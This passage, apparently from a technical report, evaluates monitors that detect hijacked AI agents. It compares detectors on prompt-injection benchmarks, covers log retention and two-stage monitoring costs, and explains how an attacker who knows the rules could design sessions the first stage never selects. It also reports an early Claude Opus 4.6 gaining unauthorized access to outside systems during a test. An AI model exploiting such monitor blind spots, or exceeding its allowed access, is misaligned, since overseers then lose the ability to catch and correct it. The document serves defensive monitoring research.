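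AlignmentCheck caught more hijacks than any of the trained detectors, but more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false. The word-frequency detector raised no false alerts in the 825 harmless sessions, but with so few sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would lower its precision to 0.77. For the reasons given earlier, its performance here is also better evidence about AgentDrift's wording than about real logs.

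Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The logistic regression with both sets of totals flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives. Its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. An operator whose users often make unusual but legitimate requests will therefore get more false alerts than one whose agents do routine work, even if hijacks are equally common.

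The same calculation for DriftNet, which has a recall of 98.5% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, gives a precision of about 0.58 at a 2% attack rate. About two in five alerts would therefore be false, even with an F1 of 0.983 on the test set.

### Rankings when tools are new

Operators often give agents new tools. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random share of the tool names in the test sessions with a marker for an unknown tool.

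| Detector | AUROC with all names known | AUROC with all names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral totals | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Tool counts and behavioral totals | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Recurrent network trained with some names masked | 0.943 | 0.794 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.765 |

The recurrent network went from the best content-blind detector to the worst as more calls went to unknown tools. When about half of the calls did, it already no longer outperformed the combined totals, and the combined totals no longer outperformed the behavioral totals alone.

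The main cause was a gap in training rather than the use of order. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned how to handle the marker that stands for one. When every tool was unknown, it flagged 74% of harmless sessions. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the marker during training reduced this to 5% to 7%, however many names were masked in testing. The network also did slightly better when all the tools were known.

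No training method can restore order that the log no longer contains. If every call has the same marker, all sessions of the same length have the same sequence, and the network can use only the behavioral totals to tell them apart. A builder could keep some of the order information by giving each new tool a broader label, such as "reads data" or "sends data". Automatic labels need checking, though, because they can miss many tools. Abbasi and colleagues searched for tools that change something using a list of fourteen words, such as "send" and "delete", and found only 44% of those that an AI assistant had marked as doing so.

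They also trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth, in which every tool was new.

| Detector | AUROC in the unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|
| Behavioral totals | 0.792–0.896 |
| Tool counts and behavioral totals | 0.739–0.862 |
| Recurrent network | 0.639–0.736 |
| Step embeddings | 0.904–0.959 |
| Word frequencies | 0.980–0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.829–0.925 |

The detectors that take text as input did much better because they don't require a tool's name to have appeared in training. A language model can infer what a tool called "transfer money" does, and a new tool's arguments and results contain familiar words.

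A detector with a good AUROC in a new domain may still need a new threshold. The step-embedding detector flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the original test, but 10.6% when web browsing was the unfamiliar domain. In banking, it caught only 35% of hijacks. An operator who adds an agent for a new kind of work should therefore check the threshold on that agent's sessions.

### Moving to another benchmark

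AgentDojo is a test environment in which attackers plant instructions in simulated workspaces, bank accounts, travel sites and Slack channels. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded sessions from five language models. The attacker achieved its goal in 2,294 of these sessions, and 392 contained no attack. The table compares detectors trained on AgentDrift with detectors of the same kind trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

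| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral totals | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool counts and behavioral totals | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930.

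New tools may explain the failure, since only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacks, the models behind the sessions and the definition of a successful attack, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

The size of the tool results was one of the strongest features of the content-blind detectors. Its relationship to hijacking differed between the two benchmarks, so a detector trained on one could misclassify logs from the other. Attackers can also partly influence this size, because the instructions they plant are part of the tool results. Builders should check how heavily a monitor relies on such features, and should not treat a high score that depends on them as evidence of security.

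The detectors trained on AgentDojo ranked in the same order as on AgentDrift, with text more useful than the sequence of tool names. But the word-frequency detector again had a shortcut, because five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks, 94.7% of the unsuccessful ones and none of the sessions without an attack. Searching for those phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998, but it detects attempted attacks whether or not the agent obeyed.

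AlignmentCheck distinguished successful attacks from unsuccessful ones better than the word-frequency detector trained on AgentDojo. It flagged 21% of the unsuccessful attacks when it ran on Llama and 6% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 31% for the word-frequency detector. AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results, so it can flag a planted instruction only if the instruction changes the agent's actions.

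AlignmentCheck's good ranking didn't guarantee useful alerts. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. With the same decision rule, the Claude version's precision would be only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Reviewers could therefore get about two false alerts for every real one on AgentDojo and about 17 on AgentDrift. Meta also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so its results there may be better than they would be on a new benchmark.

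### Harm that depends on order

These benchmarks are a poor test of whether a monitor can detect harm that depends on order, because none of them defines harm by the order of two actions that would each be legitimate at the right time. An AgentDrift session counts as hijacked if at least one of its steps is hijacked. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was reached, and in RAS-Eval the attacker alters arguments or results.

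In one AgentDrift session, a user asks about a bank loan. The agent looks up the fees, receives a fake policy, and responds by adding the attacker's address as a beneficiary. Recognizing the harm requires knowing the user's request and the beneficiary's name, but not whether the agent checked the account balance before or after looking up the fees.

A monitor could therefore score almost perfectly on AgentDrift and still be unable to tell whether an approval came before a payment. So the small benefit of order in these studies doesn't justify discarding it when an operator has precedence rules to enforce. The studies do support the narrower claim that the text of a hijacked agent's calls usually reveals more than their order, at least when the attacker isn't trying to avoid the monitor.

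None of these comparisons included an attacker who adapted to the detectors. Of the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Dang's test of Praetor included one. Such an attacker could keep the totals normal, and the order of actions might then help detection more than it did here.

AgentDrift's logs would still suit the relabeling control described earlier. Its banking sessions contain 1,702 balance checks and 1,362 transfers, so a builder could relabel each session that contains both, according to which came first. If the recurrent network learned the new labels, the builder would next test it on pairs with equal counts.

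## Choosing what to store and how to combine monitors

What an operator stores limits every later investigation. For example, an operator who keeps only totals can't check last month's sessions against a rule written today that requires one action to come before another.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where Anthropic needed the full record. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later use Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests.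 Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Six kinds of record

The table below compares six ways to record the pump session. It assumes four bytes for each number or time stamp, one byte for an action name stored as a code, 60 bytes for the selected arguments of each call, and four bytes per token of text. The third column gives the storage needed for a year at 100,000 such sessions a day.

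| Record | Bytes per session | One year | Rules it adds | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 32 | 1.2 GB | Presence and quantity | How much the agent did |
| Totals for every ten seconds | 160 | 5.8 GB | Approximate rates; precedence if the two actions fall in different windows | When the agent did it |
| Ordered action names with times | 50 | 1.8 GB | Precedence and exact rates | The steps of the work |
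| The same with selected arguments | 650 | 24 GB | Rules about particular files, recipients and amounts | Whom the user writes to and which files they use |
| Written ledger of 1,100 tokens | 4,400 | 161 GB | Many rules that depend on what the user asked for | Most of what the session was about |
| Full log | 60,000 | 2,190 GB | Rules about the wording of messages and files | Everything in the session |

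Storing the name of each call in order takes less space here than storing totals for each ten-second window, and it lets a monitor check more rules. Totals save space only if the agent makes more than about six calls per window.

Action names are enough only for rules the operator had in mind when choosing the labels. If the company decides next year that suppliers' test results are confidential too, the list of names will show only that the agent read an ordinary file at step 4. If the log also included the file's path, the operator could relabel the old sessions and apply the email rule again. Storing amounts in order also lets the operator check a limit on a running balance.

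An operator can store selected arguments in unreadable form, for example by replacing each email address with a keyed hash, a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, so software can still check whether a recipient was on an approved list. But the code hides the address's domain, so the operator would need to store the domain in a separate field to apply a later rule about recipients at outside companies.

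Raw storage for a year of full logs would cost about $44 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, although a service that indexes them for searching may charge far more. Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete full logs early. One compromise is to keep them for a few months with restricted access, and to keep ordered names and selected arguments for longer.

Any time limit on storage will lose some cases. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during a test in January. An operator with a 90-day limit would have deleted the transcript of that test by early May.

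### Writing a ledger once and checking it many times

A ledger is a short factual account of a session that a language model writes for later checks. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested ledgers on 900 sessions, 300 from each of three benchmarks. Besides SHADE-Arena, whose agents may have a secret goal, they used τ-bench, which covers customer service for airlines and shops, and the part of τ²-bench that covers a telephone company. The method has three steps:

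1. A language model reads the session once, without knowing any of the rules, and writes a chronological account of every action with its targets, amounts and outcome.
2. When somebody writes a new rule, a second model receives the rule and the ledger, but not the original log.
3. The second model gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

Both models were Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. The comparison below includes three alternatives. In two of them, either the same model or a larger one rereads the log for each rule. In the third, the 12B model reads a list of tool names, addresses and amounts that a script extracted. The figures are average AUROCs. Combined rules depend on several facts, such as an email's recipient and the addresses in the user's request.

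| Rules | Ledger, 12B model | Log, 12B model | Log, 31B model | Extracted list, 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| τ-bench, combined | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |

Most of the ledger's gain on SHADE-Arena's combined rules came from one rule, which forbids emailing anyone the user has not mentioned. On that rule the ledger scored 0.840, compared with 0.591 for rereading with the same model.

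The 12B model seems to have had trouble finding the relevant facts in a long log. When it received both the ledger and the full log, its AUROC on SHADE-Arena's combined rules fell to 0.691. When it reread the log and listed the relevant actions before judging, it did about as well as with the ledger, but each check took about 30,000 tokens instead of 2,100.

Checking eight rules separately on a SHADE-Arena session took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the session for each rule. The ledger used fewer tokens even with only two rules. But the saving depends on the rules arriving at different times. In a test with ten rules in a single prompt, rereading took 51,000 tokens and the ledger took 48,000. These figures count tokens read and written equally, although providers usually charge more for written tokens.

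Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long outputs. On sessions where agents operated a computer, the ledger scored 0.770 and rereading 0.896, because most of the evidence was in file contents and command results. The ledger also scored 0.127 lower than rereading on two rules that required judging what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action. In the pump session, a ledger might record that the agent emailed the supplier but leave out the price it offered. In τ²-bench, where customers also use tools, ledgers often failed to record whether the customer or the agent had acted, which led to false alerts.

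The extracted list did best on τ-bench's single-action rules, partly because the script could read tool arguments that were missing from half of the logs the language models received. It was useless for τ-bench's two combined rules, which involve the total number of orders the agent changed and the total amount of money it charged or refunded.

Ordinary software is better suited than a language model to checking rules about totals, because it counts and adds exactly. The larger model's lead on τ-bench's combined rules suggests that the small model had trouble counting and adding. Nagarajan and colleagues used scripts to determine the correct verdicts for all the rules in the table, so a script could replace the monitor for these rules if somebody wrote one for each new rule. They did not test having a language model write the scripts.

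None of the rules in the table depends on the order of two actions, so the study doesn't show whether ledgers preserve order reliably. The swapping test described earlier for written summaries would show this. Nagarajan and colleagues also didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. They advise restricting access to ledgers as strictly as to logs, and keeping the original logs because a fact missing from the ledger is missing from every later check.

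### What operating-system records add

System-call records can reveal what a tampered tool does. King and colleagues measured how much these records add to tool logs, which in their study also included descriptions of the available tools. The table shows AUROCs averaged across ten detectors for three of the study's twelve attack types.

| Attack | Tool log | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
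| Copying credentials into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting a misleading reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

System calls help when a tool secretly reads or writes files. They help less when an attack only changes text, because the computer does much the same work with or without the attack. On kinds of attack absent from its training data, every detector did better with both system calls and the tool log than with the tool log alone. XGBoost's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.703 to 0.850.

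The labels somewhat favored system calls. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if their software found signs of the attack's effect, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs it looked for those signs only in the system calls. But when they kept only the malicious sessions with signs in the tool log, several detectors still did better on new kinds of attack with system calls than with the tool log.

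The order of system calls added little here. Four neural networks that read the raw stream of calls had average AUROCs between 0.517 and 0.578 on new kinds of attack, and the two that ignored order did slightly better than the two that used it. A language model trained on a short summary of counts, network addresses and temporary files reached 0.836. Part of the reason is again that the labels depended on which calls occurred and how often, not on their order.

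This makes totals a sensible long-term record of system calls. An average session has roughly 3,500 events, which would take up 350,000 bytes at an assumed 100 bytes each, nearly six times the size of the full log of the pump session. The 57 numbers that King and colleagues computed from those events would fit in 228 bytes, so an operator can keep the numbers for years and delete the raw events after a few days.

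However, such totals depend on the software that runs the agent. One detector's average AUROC was only 0.662 on sessions from a different agent. King and colleagues traced this to the number of temporary files. Claude Code had created some in every training session, while the other agent created none in 57% of its sessions.

### Using rules to select what a language model reads

A language model can monitor an agent by reading only the actions selected by rules that take little compute to run. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested this on recorded workplace tasks. Some of their rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match an action only if it follows another, such as an outgoing message after access to sensitive data.

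When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the proposed action and the agent's recent history, then classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the session. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also revised the rules and the classification prompt over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alerts. The test had 81 harmful and 68 harmless sessions.

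| What the language model inspects | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Inspections per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the first version of the rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used less than a third of the tokens but caught seven fewer harmful sessions. Ten harmful sessions were caught only by full inspection. In five of these, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks for which the log recorded only the item's number on the page, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the language model received the relevant actions but underrated their severity.

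The false-alert rate is less certain than it appears in the table. It rests on four of 68 harmless sessions, and on a separate validation set the same system flagged eight of 33, or 24.2%. The detection rate includes 14 sessions, out of 59 caught, that the system flagged only because the model's provider had refused to process the request. Zhang and colleagues counted these refusals as detections. One refusal occurred because a task called for taking screenshots "silently", and removing that word prevented it. Without these 14 detections, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

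Anthropic used a similar design on stored transcripts. Its first search for tests in which Claude had reached outside systems covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that matched. The second search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

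Combining monitors helps most when they miss different sessions. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying of these incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the attack as simulated. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the same kinds of behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes using both a classifier that can stop a tool call before it runs and monitors that read transcripts afterward.

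### A cost example

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 sessions a day, each with 15,000 tokens like the pump session, and 100 of them are harmful. A count-based monitor and a set of precedence rules both check every session. The count-based monitor selects 1,200 sessions, 45 of them harmful, and the rules select 1,000, 40 of them harmful. Both select 200 of the same sessions, including 15 harmful ones, so together they select 2,000 sessions, or 2% of the total, including 70 of the 100 harmful ones.

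This first stage would need less than a second of computing a day if it took 7 microseconds per session, as Gurram's error-counting monitor did.

An LLM monitor then reads each selected session once and writes a 300-token answer. King and colleagues price Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, so each session costs 1.65 cents. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. It would flag 5% of harmless sessions if it read them all, but it flags 20% of the selected ones because those already look unusual.

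| Sessions the LLM monitor reads | Cost per day | Harmful sessions caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $1,650 | 90 | 4,995 |
| The 2,000 selected | $33 | 63 | 386 |

The larger saving is in reviewers' time. At five minutes per alert, the two-stage system requires about 37 hours of review a day, compared with about 424 for reading everything. A cheaper model would reduce the $1,650 but not the number of alerts.

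The rule against sending email after a confidential read would flag the pump session for the second stage. The LLM monitor could then check whether the email disclosed a price limit. This check requires the text of both steps, so the operator has to keep the full log at least until the review is finished.

The system's overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage:

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

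The 0.90 applies only to harmful sessions that reach the LLM monitor. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 70, because the other 30 never reach it. Loosening the first stage may therefore help more than buying a better model. If the first stage selected 4,000 sessions, 85 of them harmful, the same LLM monitor would catch 76 or 77. The extra reading would cost $33 a day, and reviewers would have more false alerts to check.

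### Reading a random sample

The operator in this example wouldn't know that the first stage misses 30 harmful sessions a day. Reviewing only the selected sessions can't reveal this, so the LLM monitor should also read a random sample of the other 98,000.

A random sample of 1,000 sessions a day would cost $16.50 and find about eight harmful sessions a month. Each one found represents about 3.6 missed every day, so finding eight in a month would suggest that the first stage misses about 29 a day. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 13 to 57, but it rules out the first stage missing only a handful. The sample would also produce about 47 false alerts a day, which would take nearly four more hours to review.

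Sampling also makes the monitors harder to evade. An attacker who knows the rules can design sessions that the first stage never selects, but can't predict which ones the sample will include. If the attacker runs 100 such sessions, the LLM monitor has about a 60% chance of reading and flagging at least one. This assumes that it flags 90% of the attack sessions it reads, which may be optimistic if the attacker has also prepared for the LLM monitor.

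People should read some of the sampled sessions that the LLM monitor judged harmless, because otherwise the sample can't show what that monitor misses. They should also check cases that seem to have an innocent explanation. When Anthropic reviewed the contractors' exchanges, its staff read the 62 transcripts that had no such explanation and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate safety tests.

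No sample can include sessions that the operator never logged. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents leaves less than 0.1% of their traffic unmonitored, mainly from custom or local setups. In the example above, 0.1% would be 100 sessions a day, which equals the total number of harmful sessions.
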